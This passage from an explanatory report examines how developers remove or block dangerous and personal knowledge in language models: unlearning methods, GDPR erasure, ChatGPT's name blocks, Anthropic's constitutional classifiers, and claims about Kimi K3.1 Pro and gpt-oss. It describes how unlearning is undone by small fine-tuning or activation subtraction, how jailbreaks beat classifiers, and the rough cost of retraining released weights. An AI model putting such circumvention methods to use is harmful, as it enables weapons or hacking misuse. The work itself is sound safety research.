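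An earlier version, described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), chose its direction by comparing the model's activity on prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", rather than at random. It then pushed the model from expert towards novice. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, this lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to guessing. The MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The team also tried to read the answers from the model's internal activity with simple classifiers, which did only slightly better than chance.

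The method changed only three layers of the model. Whatever the weights in the other layers held about biology remained, even though those results look like removal.

### Scrambling GPT-2's telephone numbers

An early attempt to remove telephone numbers changed even less of the model. OpenMined's *Scrambling Memorized Info in GPT-2* describes how a programmer tried to stop GPT-2 from completing numbers it had memorised. GPT-2 has a single token for most groups of three digits, so it can write the middle of a US telephone number in one step. The programmer swapped these tokens around in the model's vocabulary, so that each one stood for different digits. The model represents each token at its input and output by a list of numbers called an embedding, and he then gave all these tokens the embedding of "000".

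The altered model could no longer distinguish between three-digit groups, and gave them all the same probability after an area code. It still sometimes produced four digits by combining two shorter tokens, which the change had not covered, so the programmer treated two-digit tokens in the same way. The model also lost the ability to predict which digits were likely in other numbers. After "Congratulations! You won 1," it still continued with three digits, but every three-digit group was equally likely.

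OpenMined published the altered model and invited people to recover the original tokens or get it to produce real personal information, but reports no systematic test of its own. Anyone could easily recover the tokens using the original GPT-2, which is public. The programmer changed only the vocabulary and embeddings, so copying the old ones back would restore the original model. Even without them, the layers between the embeddings still hold whatever they had learned about which digits follow which.

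### How much came back in 2024

Two studies from 2024 tested whether newer methods had removed knowledge or only hidden it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked versions of Zephyr-7B treated with RMU and NPO, and a third version they had trained to refuse questions about the same subjects using DPO, a common method. Before these treatments, the model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions.

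| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 examples of the removed material | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Cancelling a direction in the internal activity | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

Ten examples are too few to teach a model weapons biology, and these came from text chosen to exclude it, so the knowledge must have been in the weights all along. Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples brought back all of it in all three versions. The method in the last row of the table requires no training. The team worked out how each protected model's internal activity differed from the original's and subtracted that difference as the model ran, which fully restored the RMU version. By these tests, RMU was slightly easier to undo than refusal training, although developers had hoped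 that unlearning would protect better. But EleutherAI's filtered models did no better on weapons questions after fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with a strict definition of removal:

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

*Y* is the fact to remove, θ is the trained model's weights, *U*(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The equation means that, apart from chance, the unlearned weights would look the same if the fact had been different. If Ellery's number had been 960148 instead of 960147, nobody should be able to tell from the weights. Gradient ascent that pushes 960147 to the bottom of the list fails this test, even though the model never gives out the number.

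Nobody can check the equation directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger designed an attack. They collected facts where knowing some doesn't help you guess the others, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If it answered the remaining questions correctly, it can't have learned the answers from the fine-tuning, so unlearning must have left them in the weights.

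The attack used 628 facts for fine-tuning and 157 for each test, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For knowledge from pretraining, it restored at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same fine-tuning. This held for RMU, gradient difference and a third method that trained the model on wrong answers. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When the researchers strengthened RMU until the model scored only 25% on the material it was meant to keep, the attack still recovered most of the historical dates.

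Removal worked better when Deeb and Roger also taught a model invented birth years for invented people by fine-tuning, then tried to remove that knowledge. The attack recovered less than 35% of the accuracy after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, though much more after RMU. With four options per question, guessing would give about 25% if the original model knew nearly every answer, so the first two methods came close to real removal. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. They warn that tests on freshly taught facts, which are common in this research, can make a method look stronger than it is. Ellery's number would usually come from pretraining, which is the harder case.

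### Distilling the model into a fresh one

Since 2024, the removal methods with the longest-lasting effects have replaced or damaged many of the old weights instead of only adjusting the model's behaviour. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows why this may be necessary. The team trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs, on both Korean and English text, until the two gave almost the same answers. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. A developer therefore can't tell from a model's answers alone how quickly the knowledge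 will return.

A real developer has no English-only model to copy, so Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and trained a new model on its outputs, a process called distillation. The new model learned English from those outputs, which no longer contained much Korean. In some tests it resisted retraining almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Distillation worked less well when the initial unlearning was poor. In an arithmetic test, the unlearning method RMU damaged much of the addition and subtraction that the model was supposed to keep, and the resulting distilled model was easier to retrain than those based on other unlearning methods.

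Training a fresh model is expensive, so the team also tried a halfway version that damages the old weights and then repairs them:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × *N*

θ_unlearned is the weights after ordinary unlearning, and *N* is random noise. α runs from 0 (keep the old weights) to 1 (discard them), and β sets the strength of the noise. The damaged model then learns from the outputs of the undamaged one until it has recovered its general ability. A higher α makes the removal last longer and the repair cost more. At the strongest setting, the method matched retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

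These models were small, with about 100 million weights in the language test, and Korean made up half of the data. The method worked less well on WMDP with Gemma 2 2B, which has 2 billion weights. It slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off between durability and general ability. Lee and colleagues think they did too little repair training, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original corpus. They expect developers, who have the original data and more computing power, to do better. Many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and unlearning first would add little to the cost.

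Other researchers have tried to make unlearning last without replacing the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights that can change slightly without undoing the removal, because fine-tuning begins with small changes. According to the survey, combining it with NPO matches a defence that simulates attacks during training and needs much more compute. In Lee and colleagues' tests, however, sharpness-aware training failed under stronger attacks.

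*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) attributes the fragility of unlearning to methods that disturb representations shared by harmful and harmless knowledge, which harmless fine-tuning then repairs. Its method changes only what is specific to the targeted facts, and the paper reports over 30 times the robustness of earlier methods on WMDP, with a thirtieth of the disruption. It also says that full safety in biology and cybersecurity would require removing orders of magnitude more facts, and that good data for this is scarce because existing collections are mostly harmless text.

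Glarou and Jaggi's method moves gradient ascent into pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered corpus, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of what they had removed. At about a billion weights, this raised the loss on general text by only 0.01, and undoing the method took about 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone. The advantage was smaller on medical exam questions. When they kept retraining well after the model had caught up on medical articles, its scores on those questions matched those of a model with only token filtering. The method also needs a new pretraining run, so developers can't apply it to models they have already released.

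### When someone asks for deletion

Ellery may have a legal right to have her data removed. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data on certain grounds, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. Deleting her page from a stored corpus is straightforward. She may also be able to demand a change to the model, but that depends on whether its weights contain personal data, and regulators disagree about this.

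Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people's rights apply to what goes into and comes out of a chatbot but not to the model itself. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that regulators should judge case by case how likely it is that someone could get personal data out of it. The Board also said that a regulator could order a developer to delete a model built on unlawfully processed data.

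The Board's view fits the evidence on memorisation better, since a model may store one person's number and not another's. But the Board's test also depends on what an attacker might do. If fine-tuning on ten harmless examples can restore what a developer removed by unlearning, a model may pass the test when asked directly but fail it after fine-tuning. This is a bigger problem for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

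Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that unlearning can't settle such requests because people expect two different things of it. One is to remove the influence of particular data from the model, and the other is to stop the model from producing certain information. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. Even if a developer removed every trace of Ellery's web page, the model might still work out her town from a customer's review. The developer could also stop the model from printing her number but leave the number in the weights. A request for erasure may mean either or both, so someone has to decide which before an engineer can choose a method.

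### What each method costs

Retraining without Ellery's page is the surest way to remove its influence, and by far the most expensive. Each of EleutherAI's models, with 6.9 billion weights, took roughly 15,000 chip-hours to train, or about $77,000 at $5 an hour. The largest commercial models cost vastly more. EleutherAI's runs each processed 550 billion tokens. If unlearning processes 10 million, it needs about one 55,000th of the computing, which costs a dollar or two. It remains cheap even with many trial runs and a lot of testing. Distillation would cost 60% to 80% as much as retraining, or about $46,000 to $62,000, if Lee and colleagues' figures hold for a model of this size.

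Łucki's and Deeb's teams undid the cheap methods, and the durable ones cost nearly as much as retraining from scratch. No developer will spend $77,000 on each request to remove a telephone number. Retraining could also expose someone else's details, as Borkar and colleagues found with email addresses. A developer can instead collect requests and add them to the filter for the next model it already plans to train. Until then, it can unlearn the number in a hosted model or block it at the output. If it has already published the weights, neither step affects the copies that other people have downloaded.

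## Blocking names, numbers and dangerous answers at the output

A developer can check a model's output before the user sees it, without changing the model's weights. The simplest check looks for a fixed string, such as a name, or a pattern, such as the format of a telephone number. Another compares the answer with the training data and blocks long copied passages. A trained classifier can assess whether a prompt and its answer amount to, say, help with a weapon. String checks need the least computing, but a string may not reliably identify the person or fact that the developer wants to protect.

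### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off at the name "David Mayer", and they soon found other names that had the same effect. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* lists David Faber, Brian Hood, Guido Scorza, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, typing a blocked name anywhere in a prompt, even halfway through a conversation, ended the chat with the message "I'm unable to produce a response". A prompt that contained Mayer's name only in reverse had the same result, which suggests that the rule also applied to the model's output.

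Several of these people had a known grievance. Hood, an Australian mayor, took legal action after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had been arrested for bribery. ChatGPT had also accused Turley, a law professor, of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper article that didn't exist. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using the GDPR to make OpenAI delete his data, and Techdirt infers that the company responded by blocking his name. Zittrain, also a law professor, said he had never asked for a block. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know why Faber, a television news anchor, was on the list.

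OpenAI explained very little and would not comment on individual cases. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a reprint of a New York Times report, quotes a spokesperson saying that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. The company also said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake.

Leaving data out of training would not have helped Turley, because the model invented the accusation and the training data contained no such article to remove. A name block is quick and stops the false story, but it also stops every true story about the person. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, sums up the apparent logic as "there is no false story if there is no discussion of the individual".

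A name block also affects everyone who shares the name. One David Mayer was a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023. In his last years he had payments frozen and travel disrupted because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used his name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether this was connected to the block. Another is David Mayer de Rothschild, whom many people online took to be the reason for it. Whichever Mayer the tool had flagged, if it had flagged a particular one, ChatGPT couldn't discuss the others either. The block was also harsher than it needed to be, since the program could have left out a single sentence. Instead, users had to open a new window to carry on, as Tangermann describes in *ChatGPT Crashes If You Mention the Name “David Mayer”*.

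OpenAI lifted the block on Mayer within days. The block on Turley was still in place in April 2025, when MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, asked ChatGPT about him repeatedly and got the same error.

OpenAI now has a formal removal procedure, set out in *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. Anyone, with or without an account, can ask the company to stop a name, email address or telephone number from appearing in answers. They have to prove their identity, link to chats that contain the details and explain why the details should be removed. Staff weigh the request against freedom of expression and the public interest, considering whether the person has a public role and how old or sensitive the information is. OpenAI may refuse, and an approved request doesn't affect search engines or other websites. The company doesn't explain how it enforces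 its decisions, so it may still use string blocks for some of them. It also trains its models to decline requests for private people's addresses and contact details.

### One blocked telephone number

Suppose a developer agrees to block Ruth Ellery's phone number, 01632 960147, in every answer. The block works whether the model memorised the number, found it on her website or generated it by chance, whereas removing it from the training data prevents only memorisation.

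A plain string match misses the number if the model writes it as 01632-960147 or +44 1632 960147. Both are ordinary formats, so this can happen without anyone trying to get round the block. The program can catch them by removing spaces and punctuation, changing +44 to 0 and comparing the resulting 11 digits. It will still miss formats that its author didn't think of, as filters for training data do. False matches are very unlikely, since a random string of 11 digits matches Ellery's number once in 100 billion tries. But if the developer listed only the last six digits, one random six-digit string in a million would match, and a busy service would regularly delete order numbers and prices.

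Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still generating it. If the program acts only when the last digit of an eleven-digit phone number arrives, the user has already seen the other ten and can reach the number's owner in at most ten calls. The service therefore has to hold back a few tokens until the program has checked what they are part of.

The block also gets in the way of people with good reasons to use the number. Someone in Harnley with an untuned piano can no longer get it from the chatbot, even though Ellery advertises it. Ellery can't have the chatbot lay out an invoice with her number on it, and a customer can't have it tidy up an email that contains her signature. The developer can solve the last two problems by exempting any number that the user has typed or pasted in, because that user already has it. But this exemption doesn't help the piano owner, and one that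 did would be hard to write, since a stalker would ask the same question in the same words.

Blocking the number also doesn't protect Ellery from someone who has it and asks whose it is. The answer contains her name, not her number, so the developer would have to block her name too, which would also block answers that name any other Ruth Ellery. If she gives up the number and the telephone company reassigns it to a clinic, the chatbot will withhold the clinic's number until somebody edits the list.

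### Checks for copied text

Copyright is a strong reason to check whether a model is copying its training data. The New York Times sued OpenAI, citing examples of ChatGPT reproducing parts of its articles almost word for word. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI called this a "rare bug" that it was working to eliminate, and accused the newspaper of choosing its examples selectively.

One way to build such a check is to index every run of *n* consecutive tokens in the corpus. As the model writes, a program looks up the latest *n* tokens and, if they are in the index, stops the answer or makes the model choose a different token. If *n* is 50, the program catches a copied newspaper paragraph but misses Ellery's whole directory entry, which is only about half that long. If *n* is 6, it catches her last six digits but also common phrases such as "at the end of the day".

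A filter that blocks only exact copies also lets through a passage with one altered word, though a reader learns the same thing from it. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocked every exact copy of training text, then showed that the model still leaked what it had memorised. Small, plausible changes to the prompt were enough, and sometimes the original prompt worked unchanged. Ippolito and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't define memorisation as exact copying.

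This criticism still applies to exact matching. Web search has added another gap, because a chatbot can now copy from a page it has just fetched, which an index of the training corpus may not include. But developers can now run classifiers that judge what an answer means. Privacy Filter, a model that OpenAI built to find personal details in text, could in principle check answers as well as training data. The best-documented classifiers of this kind, however, deal with weapons.

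### Classifiers trained on written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to stop its models from giving out information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, the list allows explaining school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for each category in the constitution. The team then translates and rephrases these, adds known jailbreak styles, mixes in ordinary harmless text, and fine-tunes two classifiers on the result.

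The input classifier checks the user's prompt. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Because the training examples include translations and paraphrases, the classifiers don't depend on particular strings.

To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. The team cared most about universal jailbreaks because someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions in a row. The team estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. The best attempt got six answers with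 detail similar to an unprotected model's.

A programming error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report look like a success at first. This was the same timing problem as with Ellery's telephone number, on a larger scale, and it had nothing to do with how good the classifier was.

That early version refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. The team then trained a second one, whose error rates are the ones people usually quote. It blocked over 95% of a set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model on its own. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. But the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the stricter early version, so they are only weak evidence of how well the second would have resisted them.

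### What later attacks found

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that people attacking a system with separate input and output classifiers found strategies where the prompt and the answer each looked harmless alone. Anthropic therefore replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the prompt. This worked better but needed about 50% more computing. To reduce the computing needed, the team added a smaller classifier that screens every exchange first and passes on only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic.

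The table counts high-risk jailbreaks, meaning those that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Prompts from testers | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million prompts | Computing, relative to the exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | about 0.67 |
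| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | about 0.19 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the older design, but that figure is based on only two jailbreaks. At the older rate, testers would have found about four in the same number of prompts on average, with about a one-in-five chance of finding two or fewer by luck. The two-stage system's result makes luck a less likely explanation. Still, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

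The newest version in the paper also uses a probe, a very small classifier that works on the protected model's own internal activity. The model has to compute this activity anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. In its basic form, it calculates:

probability of harm = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of numbers representing the model's activity at the current token, *w* and *b* are learned in training, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A single odd token could trigger the probe, so during training the team averages the totals over consecutive tokens before converting them. The probe screens all traffic, and anything suspicious goes to a second stage that combines the probe with a separate classifier.

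This system uses about a fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier does. If the 2025 version's 23.7% overhead is a fair starting point, it adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run the model. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a strategy that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The team also ran the system on real traffic without blocking anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

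A service with ten million exchanges a day would flag 5,000 of them at a rate of 0.05%, compared with 38,000 at the earlier rate of 0.38%. The flags won't be spread evenly. If 1% of exchanges are about chemistry or biology and all the flags fall on those, one in 20 gets flagged, which a working virologist would notice. The 0.05% also includes any requests that deserved blocking, so it isn't a pure error rate.

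Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse, and so less useful to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two evasive strategies on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. They point out that the gap between the two suggests a better strategy could keep more of the model's ability.

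### Changing the rules after release

An output filter is much easier to correct than a training corpus. OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" within days, and Anthropic can rewrite a line of its constitution and retrain a classifier without changing the underlying model. If a developer leaves virology out of the corpus and later regrets it, it has to train the model on the subject.

A developer can also set a filter differently for different users. In June 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos 5 model only to vetted companies, and a related model, Fable 5, to everyone else. *ai ban* (Masnick, 2026) describes how Fable 5's safeguards passed suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so that a user with an innocent question still got an answer. To vary access by leaving data out of training, the developer would have to train a separate model for each group or build one with removable parts.

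Output filters have the clearest advantage over removing training data when a model can search the web. OpenAI acknowledges that personal details in ChatGPT's answers can come from web searches, which cleaning the training data doesn't affect. An output filter checks the whole answer, wherever the details came from.

These controls depend on the developer running the model. Soon after Fable 5's release, a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic shut off access to both models, which it could do because they ran on computers it controlled. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can run it without the filters. Users can also avoid the filters on a hosted model if the developer filters only some of the ways to reach it, as OpenAI did with the blocked names.

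## Judging a developer's claim that a capability was removed

Output filters offer no protection once a model's weights are public, so a developer's safety claims about an open-weight model have to depend on the weights themselves. Two developers have cited data filtering. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had filtered knowledge useful in making weapons out of the pretraining data for its open-weight model gpt-oss. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had cut hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Outsiders can't repeat either training run, so they have to judge these claims by what the companies report and by their own tests of the released weights.

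### Questions to ask

- What did the developer remove, and at which stage of training? Leaving material out of post-training can't take away what the model already learned in pretraining.
- Which unfiltered model did the developer use for comparison? The best choice is a twin, a model with the same design and the same training except for the filter. An older model differs in too many other ways.
- What did the test measure, and how many tasks did it include? A test of recall can miss practical skill, and a short test can't detect a small change.
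- How much retraining did the removal survive, and on what data?
- What tools did the model have during the test? A model that scores badly from memory may do well once a user gives it a search engine or the right documents.
- Who checked? The developer usually picks the test, the settings and the rivals, so an outside check is worth most if the outsiders can test the filtered model and its twin.

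### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

While developing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it that. As Maier explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company traced the skill to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning and to security material in the data for mid-training, a phase between the main part of pretraining and post-training. Moonshot removed both for the open-weight release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

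Neither of these is the main part of pretraining. The Kimi announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of an earlier model, Kimi K3, with much more computing used for post-training. The new model therefore inherits whatever K3 learned about hacking in its original pretraining, and Maier does not mention a filter at that stage when describing the removal. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Moonshot removed the data from the "training corpus", which a reader could easily take to mean everything the model learned from.

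It isn't clear how a filter on mid-training fits with a model that Moonshot describes as post-trained. The company may have gone back to an earlier copy of K3 and repeated mid-training on filtered data, or it may have added a new round of mid-training to the finished model, in which case the filter could only prevent further learning. Either way, the filtering came late, and Rathi and Radford found late filtering much less effective.

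K3's own abilities also make it unlikely that Moonshot had thoroughly filtered hacking material out of its pretraining data. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes for AI security, tested K3 jointly and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. K3 was well behind the leading American models, which reached step 28.5 on average, but it clearly knew a lot about hacking.

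### The drop from 90.5% to 81.0%

Moonshot trained a twin model on unfiltered data, which few developers have done at this scale, and compared the two on an in-house test called xdev-bench-hard. Antipov (2026) describes the test in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*. Its tasks reproduce real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and the Exim mail server. The model gets the source code, the program and a short hint. It then has three tries to write an exploit that runs code of its choice in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and to retrieve a hidden string as proof. There is no strict limit on time or output length.

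The twin solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81.0%. A company can make this difference sound small by saying that the released model solved about 10% fewer tasks, or large by saying that it failed twice as many (19% instead of 9.5%).

The test also appears to be short. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, lists two more scores, for Kimi K3 and for an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All four scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks.

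| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro's unfiltered twin | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

A multiple of 21 would also fit, but with 42 tasks, for example, every score would have to be an even number of tasks. If the test does have 21 tasks, the filter's whole measured effect is two tasks. The case most favourable to Moonshot is that the twin solved the same 17 tasks as the released model and two more. Even then, if the filter had done nothing, either model would have been equally likely to be the one that solved each of those two tasks, so the twin would be the one that solved both one time in four by chance. The filter may well have had some effect, but this is weak evidence for it.

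The improvement over K3 is much too large to be luck. Training raised the score by 57.2 percentage points with the security material and by 47.7 without it, so the filter removed about a sixth of the gain. Most of the new hacking skill evidently came from something Moonshot kept, such as general programming practice, or from security material the filter missed.

An attacker can also make more than three tries. If every task were equally hard, the scores would imply that the twin succeeds in about 54% of single tries and the released model in about 43%. With five tries, the released model would then solve about 94% of the tasks, more than the twin did in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and more tries don't help with a task the model can never solve, so extra tries probably help less than this. Moonshot could show how much less by publishing scores for one try and for many.

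The absolute score is hard to interpret too. Antipov warns that 81% doesn't mean Kimi can break into eight programs out of ten, since the tasks were specially prepared and the model had a hint and the vulnerable code. In the government test of K3, the two institutes also ran it on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 never got as far as running its own code, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. K3 solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test, which requires that same final step, so Moonshot's tasks were probably easier for K3, or the hints and extra tries made a large difference.

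### What outsiders can check now

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Anyone with enough hardware can now test the released model, but measuring the filter's effect also requires the twin, which Moonshot has good reason to keep private. Moonshot could invite an institute such as UK AISI to its premises to test both models, under an agreement to publish the result. As of early December 2026, the two governments don't seem to have published any test of K3.1 Pro like the one they ran on K3.

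*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports an outside test of the model's refusals rather than of the removed skill. K3.1 Pro refused almost all direct requests for help with attacks, but its refusals were easy to get round. Any lasting protection against misuse for hacking therefore has to come from what the model can't do.

Antipov notes that nobody has reported how hard it is to restore the skill that Moonshot tried to weaken. The computing for a modest attempt would be cheap. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for any one token, and training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token. Fine-tuning it on 305 million tokens, as EleutherAI did with its filtered models, would therefore need about 190 exaFLOPs, or around $630 of computing at the prices in the protein study. The real cost would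 be higher, because so large a model is hard to run efficiently. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the weights as 8-bit, so they fill about 2.8 terabytes. Holding them takes some 20 H200 chips, and retraining them takes more.

That would stop most individuals working at home, but not a criminal group that can rent a cluster. Replacing the reinforcement learning tasks may be harder, because someone has to build each one with a working target and an automatic check, and the model has to attempt it many times. An attacker may not need to restore anything, though, since doing so would gain them only two more tasks out of 21.

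### Moonshot's reason for stopping there

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it never promised a model that can't hack. According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been available for at least three months. It also argues that defenders need such tools, for example to inspect old software that rarely gets a security review, and that the capability should spread gradually.

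By Moonshot's own figures, the filter changed K3.1 Pro's rank among open models. The twin would have been ahead of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and the released model is behind it. If an attacker can already download a slightly better model, K3.1 Pro adds little to what they can do on this kind of task. But the twin's lead and the released model's shortfall are probably only one task each, which is too small a difference to support a release policy.

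The comparison with closed models also offers limited reassurance, because UK AISI and CAISI had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary users get those models with the safeguards on, and the developer can close a user's account. An open-weight model that is slightly less capable may therefore be more useful to an attacker than the best closed one. If every developer is allowed to release models just behind the frontier, freely available hacking skill will rise as fast as the frontier, a few months behind it.

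### gpt-oss

OpenAI's claim concerns an earlier stage of training. According to the gpt-oss model card, quoted in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025), OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o, a hosted model. Pretraining is the right stage for keeping knowledge out of the weights, and weapons biology is a better target for filtering than hacking because more of it consists of specific facts.

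The quoted passage doesn't give the number of documents the filter removed or missed. Reusing a filter saves work, but one that was good enough for GPT-4o, which has other safeguards, may not be good enough for gpt-oss. Marosi and Antal's chess experiments also suggest that the documents a filter misses matter more in a better model.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested the effect of retraining by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, with web browsing for the biology tasks. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below the "High" danger level in its risk framework. OpenAI thought that gpt-oss might be slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models of the time, but that it did not advance the frontier much.

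This kind of test, which covers tools as well as retraining, comes closer to showing what an attacker could end up with, which is what the public needs to know. But comparing gpt-oss with o3 doesn't show what the filter contributed, because a weaker model could score below o3 with or without a filter. To isolate the filter's effect, a developer has to put an unfiltered twin through the same retraining. Moonshot compared its model with a twin but reported no retraining, while OpenAI's main comparison included retraining but no twin. OpenAI's results, like Moonshot's, will also become less informative over time, because attackers will get better data, better methods and stronger models to help them, while the weights of gpt-oss stay the same.

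### The dispute over filtering as a safeguard

Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, sees the secrecy as a large part of the problem. According to Goldman, she thinks companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the money to study filtering properly but reveal little about pretraining because of competition and copyright. She also objects to the industry's argument that its datasets are too big for anyone to know what is in them. EleutherAI ran the *Deep Ignorance* experiment partly to disprove this argument and to give other developers a published method to improve on.

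Researchers who value filtering mostly regard it as one safeguard among several. They value it because it takes little compute, its effects last longer than those of refusal training, and developers of open-weight models have few other options.

Jerry Wei, a researcher at Anthropic, has written that the company tried filtering this kind of data and found that filtering did not give enough assurance against misuse. Wei expects the difficulty to grow as models use tools to do their own research and rely less on what they learned in training.

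The argument holds even for a perfect filter, one that leaves nothing about a dangerous subject in the model's weights, can't be undone by retraining, and leaves the model as good as ever at everything else. The model can still search the web for the subject, read what it finds and reason about it. To prevent that, the developer has to monitor the model or train it to decline such work, and the filter adds no protection whether or not those measures succeed.

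The last step doesn't follow, because safeguards fail only some of the time. A jailbreak might work for only a few messages before the classifier detects it, and an attacker who has to find and supply documents may use up those messages sooner than one who can simply ask. The argument also assumes a hosted model. Nobody monitors a downloaded model, so its developer can't rely on the measures that are supposed to make the filter unnecessary.

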